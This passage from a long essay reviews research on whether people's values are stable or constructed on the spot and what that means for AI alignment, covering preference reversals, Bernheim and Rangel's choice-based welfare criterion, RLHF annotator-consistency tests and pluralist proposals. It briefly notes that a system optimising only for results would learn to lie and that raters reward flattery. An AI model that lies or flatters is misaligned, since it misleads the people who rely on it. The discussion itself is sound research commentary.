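Slovic thinks people often construct their preferences when asked about them, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgery or environmental policy. He illustrates this with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." A constructed preference is like the third umpire's pitches, because a person forms it while answering, out of whatever the question makes prominent.

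His mechanism is that the response format changes how much weight each attribute gets. A simple version is:

U_m(x) = Σ_k w_km · a_k(x)

Here U_m(x) is how good option x seems under method m, a_k(x) is how good x is on attribute k (such as the chance of winning), and w_km is the weight of attribute k under method m. Unlike the importance of a value in the latent-variable model, these weights depend on the method.

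For the bets, the important weight is on the size of the prize, which, like a price, is an amount of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the risk. They adjust too little, so they barely overprice a near-certain $4 but greatly overprice an unlikely $16. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. Slovic's general principle, which he calls compatibility, is that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer.

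In a 1990 study that Slovic describes, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested where the inconsistency came from by offering people a fixed sum between their two prices. The person who priced the bets at $4 and $6, for example, could be offered $5. If they prefer $5 to the $ bet, they priced that bet higher than their choices support. If they prefer the $ bet to $5, and $5 to the P bet, their preferences are circular. In the study, 10% of reversals were circular. The other 90% were mismatches between prices and choices, and prices that were too high for the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals. Slovic adds that "too high" means only higher than the person's choices imply, and that the choices need not be the true preference.

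Compatibility also predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. When Slovic and his colleagues replaced the cash with prizes such as a week of free films or a dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. The drop supports compatibility as a mechanism, although the remaining 24% suggests it is not the whole explanation.

A second mechanism, prominence, bears more directly on conflicts between values. When people choose, they tend to pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, because that is easy to do and to justify. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. About 67% chose the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one number missing, and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. The researchers inferred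 each person's preference from the number they gave, and only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. A government using these two questions to find out how much its citizens valued life against money would get opposite answers.

Economists face this problem when they ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland or clean the air. In a study Slovic cites, Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare better air quality with a better computer. Respondents tended to choose the air but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% did both. Slovic thinks people look for reasons when they choose, and have nobler reasons for wanting clean air, but think about what computers cost when they set a price. He endorses the conclusion that designers of such surveys should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

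### Values with few reasons behind them

People could construct their preferences about particular options, such as bets and road programmes, while holding stable general values. Maio and Olson (1998) applied the argument to values themselves in *Values as truisms*. They proposed that values are truisms, which are beliefs that are widely shared and rarely questioned. In their view, most people agree that equality is important but have few arguments ready to support it.

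The researchers asked people to analyse their reasons for particular values. People who already had good reasons could list them and keep their opinions, whereas people without them would have to search for some, and what they found might change their opinions. Analysing reasons did change people's values, though in a second experiment it did so only when the researchers had not supplied supporting reasons beforehand. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, then showed that people who had first built up a defence of equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it.

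These experiments make values look easy to change, but they do not show that values do not exist. A person can care about equality for decades without having to defend it. It is also not clear that more thought brought people closer to a truer answer. In Maio and Olson's third experiment, ratings made after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well than the earlier ratings did, though only among people who tend to adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation. The truism account could also explain the common ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found across countries. If people everywhere learn that kindness is good and rarely have to argue for it, they will agree on it in surveys, even if each person has few reasons to support their answer.

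### Orderly prices at arbitrary levels

Some of the best evidence for stability comes from researchers who think the question constructs the answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six products to 55 business students. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then gave the most they would pay for it, knowing that a random draw could make either answer binding. The digits served as an anchor, a starting number that should not affect the answer. The table compares the average prices given by students whose numbers were in the lowest and highest fifths.

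| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers offered two to three times as much. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar share valued the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a wide range of acceptable prices, that something irrelevant determines their first answer within that range, and that they then keep later answers consistent with the first.

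The order is less certain across different kinds of product. Students with the lowest numbers offered more for the book than for the rare wine, and more for the chocolates than for the average wine, while students with the highest numbers did the opposite. Each average comes from only about 11 students, so chance may explain these reversals. Still, the result of over 95% applies to pairs in which one item is clearly a better version of the other.

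Further experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. Participants heard it before naming the payment they would require to hear it again. In one experiment, 90 students first turned the first three digits of their social security number into a payment and said whether they would accept it. Those with high numbers then asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those with low numbers. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. When they later ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the anchor did not affect its rank. In another experiment, students bid against one another in small groups. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups with different anchors did not converge, so a market can make people's bids more consistent without removing the anchor's effect.

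Later replications have often found a weaker anchoring effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, and Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) found a smaller effect than the original when they repeated one of the noise experiments. The threefold differences in the table are therefore a poor guide to how far an anchor usually moves a price.

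Legal judgments show a similar split between order and amount. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein gave jury-eligible Texans descriptions of personal injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, some rated how severely to punish it, and others set punitive damages in dollars. People largely agreed on which cases were more outrageous and deserved more punishment, but their dollar awards varied enormously. Kahneman and his colleagues attribute this to the scales. A rating scale has a labelled top and bottom, whereas a dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit or agreed reference point, so two equally angry jurors can award $100,000 and $10 million. The results are evidence of a shared core of moral judgment, but they don't show that any one juror would rank the cases the same way by both methods.

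### How much order survives

The strong version of this view is that people often have no stable values to find. Grether and Plott came close to this claim when they wrote that preference reversals suggest "no optimization principles of any sort" behind even simple choices. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by Ariely and colleagues, considers the possibility that people do not reliably know whether they like even a familiar activity. The moderate version is that people do rank things in a stable order, and only the amounts they attach to them are arbitrary.

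The strong claim is too sweeping. Converse found steady opinions among people who cared about an issue, and the anchor did not change how annoying students found the noise compared with a blood test. The moderate claim is also too simple, because preference reversals change the order of people's preferences. Showing people one option at a time can change the order too. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw both candidates preferred the second, but people who judged only one favored the first, probably because a number of jobs is hard to evaluate alone.

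People's ranking of options seems most stable when one option is clearly better on the attribute that matters, as with two wines of different quality or noises of different lengths. It is much less stable when each option is better in a different way, as in most conflicts between values. Neither helping others nor independence, for example, is a better version of the other. According to the weighting account, choices in these conflicts should favour the value that is easier to justify, and prices should favour the one more obviously connected to money. Without a prediction like this, which could turn out to be wrong, anyone could explain any disagreement between methods after the fact by saying that people had constructed their answers.

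## The proposal to act only on what survives every method

People who have to act on others' values can rarely wait for researchers to settle whether those values existed before anyone asked about them. A cautious policy is to use only the comparisons that come out the same under every method. Those who think people have stable values could accept this policy because measurement error is least likely to have produced these comparisons, and those who think people construct their answers could accept it because the way of asking didn't change the result.

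The most exact version of this policy comes from economics. *Beyond revealed preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) sets out a way to judge which of two options is better for a person whose choices conflict.

### Choices without hidden preferences

Many behavioural economists deal with conflicting choices by assuming that each person has a true utility, a measure of what is really good for them, which some choices reflect poorly. Bernheim and Rangel do not make this assumption. In their view, choices can guide a planner simply because the person made them, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. Their method therefore works the same way whether Schwartz or Slovic is right about where people's answers come from.

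They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is the ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is any feature of the situation that may affect the person's choice but that a planner ignores when judging how good the options are. Examples are the time of the choice, the presentation of the options, a "status quo" label on one of them, or an anchor number. Other economists call such a feature a frame.

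It isn't always obvious whether a feature belongs to the option or to the frame. If every detail counted as part of the option, no option would appear in two situations, and a choice in one would be no guide to any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would stay the same if a planner made the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The moment at which the person decides no longer applies when a planner decides, so it belongs to the frame. They don't treat hunger as a frame, because it affects how good a meal is for the person.

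The planner also needs a welfare-relevant domain, which is the set of choice situations from which the planner is willing to take guidance. The unambiguous choice relation, P*, then has a short definition:

x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) in the domain where both x and y are available, the person does not choose y.

The person doesn't have to choose x every time. A third option can win, as long as y never does.

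### Three options and two frames

Suppose a patient has three possible treatments, x, y and z. A doctor can describe the same results either as survival rates or as death rates. The table shows which treatment the patient would choose in each case.

| Available treatments | Survival rates | Death rates |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | x |
| x and z | x | x |
| y and z | y | z |
| x, y and z | x | x |

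The patient never chooses y or z when x is available, so x P* y and x P* z. If the patient loses consciousness and all three treatments are in stock, the doctor can use P* to choose x. If the hospital has run out of x, P* does not rank y and z, because the patient chooses y over z under one frame and z over y under the other. The patient makes a definite choice under each frame, so they are not indifferent, but P* gives the doctor no grounds for preferring one of those choices to the other.

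If both methods count, P* also leaves Lichtenstein and Slovic's two bets unranked for the student who always chose the safer one but always put a higher price on the riskier one. This assumes that putting a higher price on a bet amounts to choosing it. Applying P* to ratings requires a similar assumption, even though a person who rates equality above wealth has not yet given anything up for equality.

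Bernheim and Rangel also apply their criterion to coherent arbitrariness, where an anchor shifts the prices people are willing to pay. For example, a shopper might pay at most $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and at most $56 after seeing a high one. P* ranks the keyboard above any sum under $16 and ranks any sum over $56 above the keyboard, but it doesn't rank the keyboard against sums in between. As the anchor's effect shrinks, this unranked range narrows and P* approaches an ordinary preference ranking.

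They prove more generally that when conflicts between choices are small, a planner who ignores them will reach nearly the same conclusions as one who uses P*. They concede that P* may rank very little when conflicts are severe.

P* can also leave options unranked when the menu changes but the frame stays the same. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours. P* allows the conclusion that taking nothing is best, because the person chose it over all thirty jams, and also the conclusion that strawberry is best, because the person chose it whenever the choice was simple enough to think through.

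### Why P* never goes in a circle

A criterion that ranked x above y, y above z and z above x would be useless to a planner, because every option would rank below another. Someone could also charge the planner a small fee for each supposed improvement, indefinitely. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never produces such a cycle if the domain includes every finite set of options under at least one frame and the person always chooses something.

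The proof is by contradiction. If there is a circle, the person can be offered all three of its options at once. They can't choose y, because x is available and x P* y. They can't choose z, because y is available, and they can't choose x, because z is. That leaves nothing to choose, which violates the second condition. The same argument works for a circle of any length.

P* can still fall short of a full ranking. In one of their examples, a person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are on offer. Then a P* b and b P* c, yet P* does not rank a above c, since the person chose c when those were the only two options. Without the three-way choice, P* would rank the options in a circle. This matters when applying P* to AI training data, because human raters often compare just two responses at a time, and such data do not meet the first condition.

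### The most anyone can say without overruling a choice

A criterion overrules a person's choice if it implies that they could have done better with another available option. A criterion that ranked nothing would never overrule a choice, but Bernheim and Rangel show that P* ranks as much as possible without doing so.

Any criterion that ranks a pair P* leaves unranked will overrule at least one of the person's choices. If P* does not rank x above y, then in at least one situation in the domain the person chose y when x was available. A criterion that ranks x above y implies that this choice was a mistake. A doctor who ranked treatment y above z, for instance, would be overruling what the patient chose when they heard the death rates.

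This is a strong argument for P* if every choice in the domain deserves equal respect. If some choices don't, it may be right to overrule them.

### Deciding which choices count

Adding a situation to the domain can never add a comparison to P*, but it can remove one by giving the person another chance to pick the lower option. Bernheim and Rangel therefore warn against admitting every conceivable choice situation, because inconsistencies might then be so common that choice would become "essentially useless as a normative guide". Taken literally, a rule to act only on what survives every method could leave nothing to act on, since an experimenter can keep inventing frames. Someone therefore has to specify which methods count and justify that choice.

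Bernheim and Rangel's answer is pruning, which means removing situations where choices are unreliable from the domain. The best reason to remove one is that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone chooses one way after hearing the options described aloud, and another way when part of the description is in writing and the room is too dark to read in. The second choice is a poor guide to what they want. Bernheim and Rangel also mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. Stepping into the road is not evidence that these visitors wanted to be hit.

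In this framework, a mistake is a choice that was made in a suspect situation and conflicts with the same person's choices in sound situations. Evidence from psychology or neuroscience can justify removing a choice but cannot replace it, so the final ranking still rests on what the person chose. Bernheim and Rangel make an exception for people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as people with dementia, for whom a planner might use the choices of similar people. If a simple test showed that the patient in the table had mistaken the death rates for survival rates, pruning that frame would leave y P* z, and P* would rank all three treatments.

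Other reasons for pruning are harder to defend. One proposal is to let people decide which of their choices should count, but that decision is also a choice made in a particular frame. Suppose someone chooses fruit when ordering lunch a week ahead, then chooses cake when the trolley arrives. They would have to decide which choice should count before the trolley arrives, so the decision would be made in advance, like the choice of fruit, and wouldn't be neutral. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation is absent, and others would trust the later one because the reward is vivid. Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't resolve this, and they would keep both and accept the ambiguity.

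Another idea is to follow what the person usually chooses and ignore rare exceptions. This would help because a single mistake can remove a ranking from P*. If someone prefers x to y but picks the wrong one 5% of the time, the chance that P* still ranks x above y is about 60% after ten independent choices and 36% after twenty. Bernheim and Rangel have two objections to counting choices. A researcher can create any number of variants of one frame, so there's no neutral way to say which choice is more common. A rare frame may also be the one in which people understand their options best. Both objections are sound, but they leave the strict criterion vulnerable to careless answers. Anyone applying it to real data will need to add some allowance for error, since P* doesn't include one.

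Their practical advice is to label doubtful situations as provisionally suspect and then check whether putting them back in changes the conclusion. This at least shows critics which exclusion a recommendation depends on.

### Testing the ratings that train AI systems

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rate or compare a model's responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers adjust the first model to score well on those predictions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have put great effort into combining the judgments of annotators who disagree, but very little into asking whether each judgment reflects a preference. They think researchers should ask this first, because no way of averaging ratings can recover a preference that didn't exist.

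Ghafouri and colleagues write an annotator's rating as r_a(x, c), where a is the annotator, x is the item and c is the condition, such as the time, wording or order. The condition corresponds to Bernheim and Rangel's d. A single rating isn't enough to tell whether there is a preference behind it, so they recommend collecting more than one. They divide responses into four types, each with its own rule.

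| Type of response | What lies behind it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way, and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Inattention, confusion or a badly designed task | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
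| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

To sort responses into these types, developers would check whether an annotator gives the same answer on a later date, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and when two responses appear in the opposite order. They would also check whether the annotator is consistent across different items about the same value. For yes-or-no judgments, the score for repeating items on a later date is the share that received the same answer, and flipping a coin would score about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, two ratings count as the same if they fall within a chosen distance, such as 15 points.

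These checks can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant something broader, because that person's answers will still look reliable.

The proposal is milder than P*. If an annotator prefers response A to response B in 75% of contexts, P* leaves the two unranked. Ghafouri and colleagues would call this a weak preference and consider it reasonable to train on. They also suggest giving each annotator a reliability score and weighting their ratings by it:

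L = Σ_a Reliability_a · L_a

L_a is the part of the reward model's training error that comes from annotator a, so the reward model learns less from people whose answers keep changing. Unlike P*, this method allows for slips, but it gives up the guarantee that the result will never contradict a choice someone made.

### What the tests found

Ghafouri and colleagues first examined PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI responses. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median annotator's scores differed by that much in 56% of their pairs, which suggests that some people with many pairs were fairly consistent.

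They then selected 44 conflicts in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and read and classified each one. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator had scored the same routine reply to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Another had given scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

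These 44 cases are weak evidence about values. Eighteen were greetings, thanks and similar small talk. Only four had ethical or political content, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude. The sample also can't show how common each type is, because it contains only ratings that had already conflicted. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the kind of content strongly predicted the classification, but they had used the content to help decide the classification, so their method partly produced this result.

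PluriHarms, in which annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, comes closer to testing values. Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons from 100 annotators. The researchers judged that the two prompts in three of the pairs made the same request in different words. For those three pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to one request for ways to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

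The large gaps made up 24% of cases for the reactor prompts and 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. The average ratings for the harmless pair were close to zero, which left little room for large gaps. The reactor prompts may not have been fully equivalent. One of them mentioned maximising power output, which might sound like an engineering question, and its average rating was 15 points lower. Some annotators may have been responding to what they saw as a real difference.

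In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful by the researchers' criteria, for example because it described cruelty to an animal more graphically. In 8% of cases, annotators rated that prompt at least 15 points less harmful than the milder one. These answers are harder to explain as a reasonable reading of the question.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. More inconsistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so their inconsistency did not cancel out as random noise mostly would. Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the others did, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65.

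Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary averaging gives too much weight to unstable and permissive judgments. Another possible explanation is that harsh raters look consistent because their scores have little room to vary. Someone who scores every prompt between 86 and 100 can never differ from themselves by 15 points. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would partly mean removing lenient ones, who may hold real and different views about harm. A further analysis found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The filter is therefore unlikely to exclude one political or social group, although it could still favour a stricter standard of harm.

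Nobody knows yet whether filtering or weighting the ratings would improve an AI system. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered or weighted ratings, and they describe the benefit as an open question. Their results do not yet justify discarding a fifth of the labels, but they do support collecting repeated ratings, which the researchers think developers could do cheaply for a small subset of items.

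### Versions that rely on agreement between people

P* and the consistency tests identify the preferences that one person keeps across methods, whereas other proposals identify those that different people share. Bernheim and Rangel's framework can combine the two. For a group, they count a change from x to y as an unambiguous improvement only if y P* x for every member, so one person who chose x over y under one frame is enough to rule it out. Most proposals for AI require agreement between people but do not check whether each person would give the same answer under another method.

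*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) provides an early example. It introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 entries for testing how well language models predict common moral judgments. The researchers wanted clear-cut cases, for example that taking a penny from the pavement is usually acceptable but taking the cash from a lost wallet is not. Several workers relabelled each entry, and the researchers threw out entries with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

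Much of the agreement in ETHICS therefore comes from the selection of cases. For the short scenarios about everyday morality, Hendrycks and colleagues told the writers to describe one action that was clearly wrong and another that was not. The data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and for questions about which of two events was more pleasant, workers answered from the viewpoint of a typical American. These choices are not serious faults in ETHICS as a test of whether a model knows basic morality, which was its purpose. If the dataset were used as an alignment target, the same selection would leave an AI system without guidance wherever people disagree.

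In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for agreement on principles instead of cases. He borrows John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and moral outlooks endorse the same principles, each for their own reasons. A Christian and an atheist might both support a ban on torture without agreeing on why torture is wrong. Human rights are one candidate for such a consensus. This kind of agreement doesn't require people to rank their values in the same order, but it gives less help when two of the agreed principles conflict.

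Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a more ambitious version in 2004 called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes converged. Because this agreement is between improved versions of people, no existing elicitation method can measure it, and a survey showing that people disagree today would not refute it. Anyone relying on it has to trust the system's prediction of where reflection would lead.

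Governments have also adopted the language of shared values. In July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping gave a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). A People's Daily essay published that November, *用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能价值观* ("Shaping the Values of AI with the Common Values of All Humanity", 2026), quotes his call to do this and lists six such values: peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom.

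The essay also explains what each value would require. Peace would mean putting humanity's common security ahead of technical efficiency and keeping AI from becoming a weapon in rivalries between states. Fairness would mean that all countries can take part equally in developing AI and writing its rules. Democracy would require more say for developing countries and algorithms that the public can inspect. Freedom would require developers to protect people's ability to direct their own lives, on condition that society remains secure.

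People's Daily cites no survey or other measurement showing that people everywhere hold these six values or would rank them similarly. Most people would probably endorse all six words, but they may not mean the same things by them. Someone in another country could take "democracy" to mean mainly competitive elections, which the essay does not mention. Two people can agree that AI should be democratic while wanting different things from it, just as two annotators can agree that a response should be helpful and still give it opposite ratings.

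## The case for a wider or different target

Suppose a novelist tells an AI assistant that she wants blunt feedback. Over the next week the assistant writes a blunt and a gentle version of each comment, such as "Chapter two is dull. Cut it." and "Chapter two has some lovely moments, but you might think about trimming it." She usually rates the gentle version higher. If her instruction and her ratings both count as choices, P* leaves the two versions unranked, and an assistant restricted to her stable core has no basis for choosing between them.

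Several groups of researchers would go further, for different reasons, and each would have the assistant do something different. None of them discusses this novelist, so their advice about her has to come from their general arguments.

### Preferences as evidence of something else

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should not treat preferences as their target. A preference leaves out the person's reasons, and without them a system can't tell how the preference will carry over to new options. In their model, people judge the options by each of their values separately, weigh those values against one another, and then decide. Sometimes the weighing doesn't produce a ranking. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not find them equally good.

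Much AI training skips these steps and assumes what researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

In this model, the probability that a person picks option c rises with its expected utility E[U(c)], and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If the novelist prefers the gentle version eight times in ten, the odds are 4 to 1, so gentleness is worth ln 4 / β, or about 1.39/β, more to her than bluntness. The model can treat her instruction only as another noisy measurement of the same utility. But she may have been answering two questions, what would help the book and what was pleasant to read.

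Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with the norms of its role. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person prefers or that a preference in one context holds in another. It leaves hard choices to the person and recognises that their values can take priority over their immediate requests. Such an assistant would treat the novelist's instruction and her ratings as two clues to what she wants. Both are consistent with wanting a better book and disliking humiliation, so it would probably name the fault plainly and respectfully, and ask whether that suited her.

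When a system affects many people, the norms should come from negotiation among them. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to favour adding up preferences instead. If every person and the AI system maximise expected utility, and the system follows any preference that everyone shares, then its utility must be a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem requires a complete utility function for each person, and the would-be emigrant doesn't have one. Adding up individual preferences can also be the wrong way to choose a norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a case where most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but a negotiated norm might give copyright holders a veto.

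Someone who wants to restrict AI to the stable core could reply that asking people what a good assistant would do is also an elicitation method, so the answers may shift with the wording too. This is a good reply to the part of the proposal that uses norms people *would* agree to if they negotiated, because nobody can observe such an agreement. It is a weaker reply to real agreements. For example, drivers have to keep to one side of the road because a rule exists, whether or not any of them had a stable preference for left or right.

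### Variation as information

Pluralists think an alignment target should represent the differences between people instead of averaging them away or leaving them out. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) describes three versions of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. In Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable answers. In steerable pluralism, someone can set the perspective the model takes. In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer about as often as a population does.

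An Overton assistant would show the novelist both comments, and a steerable one would stay blunt until she changed the setting. A distributional assistant would copy her own mix of ratings and so be blunt at random about a fifth of the time, which neither her instruction nor her ratings support. This design makes more sense for a model that has to reflect public opinion than for one that serves a single user.

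A person's choices and preferences also vary over time. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of an employee who values transparency but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asks them to. They argue that people make such short-term compromises and later return to their values, so a system should reason about values over long periods. The novelist may want blunt comments on early drafts and gentle ones just before publication. A system could handle this by weighting values differently in each context, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider adequate for systems with a limited scope.

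In Slovic's account of constructed preferences, weights also change, but they change with the elicitation method. The two sides therefore disagree about which changes deserve respect. A writer has reason to want different feedback at different stages of a draft, but not because two comments appear in a different order on a screen. Her ratings alone won't show which of these caused a change.

Alignment research has paid little attention to such distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They describe a recent "pluralist turn" but add that methods for training on preferences still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. Their sample consists of highly cited papers from 2016 to 2024 that build on four well-known ones, so it represents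 mainstream work better than the newest pluralist work.

A defender of the stable core can accept part of the pluralist case. A preference for bluntness on early drafts and gentleness on late ones could come out the same under every method, and if it does, it belongs in the core. If the pattern never repeats, the pluralist may be preserving something as meaningless as the effect of someone's social security number on what they will pay for a keyboard. This reply works only if there is a limit on how finely contexts can be divided, because a person's answers could never conflict if every conversation counted as a new context.

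### When consistent values are bad

Kazeev and Phan object that people can hold harmful values consistently. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. An AI system that faithfully served those adults would help them hit their children. Kazeev and Phan similarly object to negotiated norms, because people who accept corruption may negotiate a norm that permits it.

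Some of their evidence is less convincing. They report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. That is a belief about how the services work, and people who hold it may hate bribery and the use of connections. Even the UNICEF figures suggest different levels of support for violent discipline, depending on whether one looks at what happens to children or at what adults say they believe.

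Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that no preference can override. An AI system should pursue competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. In symbols, it chooses the reply r that does the following:

maximise C(r), subject to r ∈ A ∩ H ∩ L

C(r) is how well the reply solves the problem, and A, H and L are the sets of accurate, honest and lawful replies. Refusing to answer satisfies all three constraints, so the system always has a permitted option, though they treat refusal as a fallback. They chose these standards because each can be judged by something other than approval: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by the system's own internal probabilities, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

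Honesty has to be a constraint because a system that pursued only good results would learn to lie. Exaggerating a treatment's chance of success can persuade a patient to keep taking it, and the novelist might be more likely to finish her book if the assistant called the dull chapter brilliant. Kazeev and Phan would forbid both lies, but they would let the assistant choose what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor does.

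They list direct and indirect communication among the differences that AI should adapt to, so the floor allows a gentle tone but restricts what a gentle comment can say. "Lovely moments" is acceptable only if the chapter has some, and "trimming" only if the assistant doesn't think she should cut the whole thing. They also believe that people rating replies in the moment reward agreement over correction, so on substance they would probably trust her instruction more than her ratings.

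The floor is a problem for a strict defender of the stable core because it protects honesty, which may not be stable across methods. According to Kazeev and Phan, users say they want honesty from AI but reward flattery when they rate its answers. The defender can exclude ratings from people who didn't realise the flattering answer was wrong. But a novelist who knows her chapter is dull and still likes hearing it praised hasn't misunderstood anything, so her rating can't be excluded on those grounds, and in her case honesty stays outside the core.

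On the other hand, the floor rules out less than Kazeev and Phan's examples suggest. They note that physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a lawfulness requirement there would not stop an assistant from advising a parent on how to do it. The assistant would have to mention the harm to children to be accurate, but the parent could accept that and ask again. Kazeev and Phan allow for further safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but those limits need a separate justification.

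### Who decides what counts as a bias

Developers could also try to correct the novelist's answers by working out which one reflects a bias and discarding it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether the "true" values behind such corrections are real, whether correcting might destroy useful information, and whether developers could abuse corrections to get rid of feedback they find inconvenient. They leave these questions open.

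Companies could abuse such corrections. One that profits from long, pleasant conversations could dismiss the novelist's instruction as wishful thinking, and one selling a tough writing coach could dismiss her ratings as hurt feelings. Both could cite real psychology. An editor would want to know that she wants firm criticism and finds it painful, and either correction would hide that.

Some apparent inconsistency is deliberate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two others to give it 6. Honest ratings would average 5. By giving 0, the evaluator lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. Their opinion is firm throughout, so the 0 is neither a bias nor a non-attitude. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, because it stays at 6 whether the evaluator answers 3 or 0.

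They also suggest letting people choose how to give feedback, including in their own words. The novelist could then explain that she wants harsh comments on the plot and kind ones on the prose, which she couldn't convey by rating two comments.

Restriction is harder to abuse than correction, because it sets both conflicting answers aside instead of declaring one of them real, but it can still be abused. A developer who disliked a stable value could exclude it by adding a test on which people waver. Filtering people has similar risks, since the inconsistent annotators in Ghafouri and colleagues' harm ratings tended to be the lenient ones. Defenders of the stable core should therefore publish their list of methods, and their reasons for excluding any, before they see the answers.

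### No inner rational agent

The economist Robert Sugden and his collaborators reject the idea that people have true preferences hidden beneath their inconsistent choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others, who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't make either valuation wrong.

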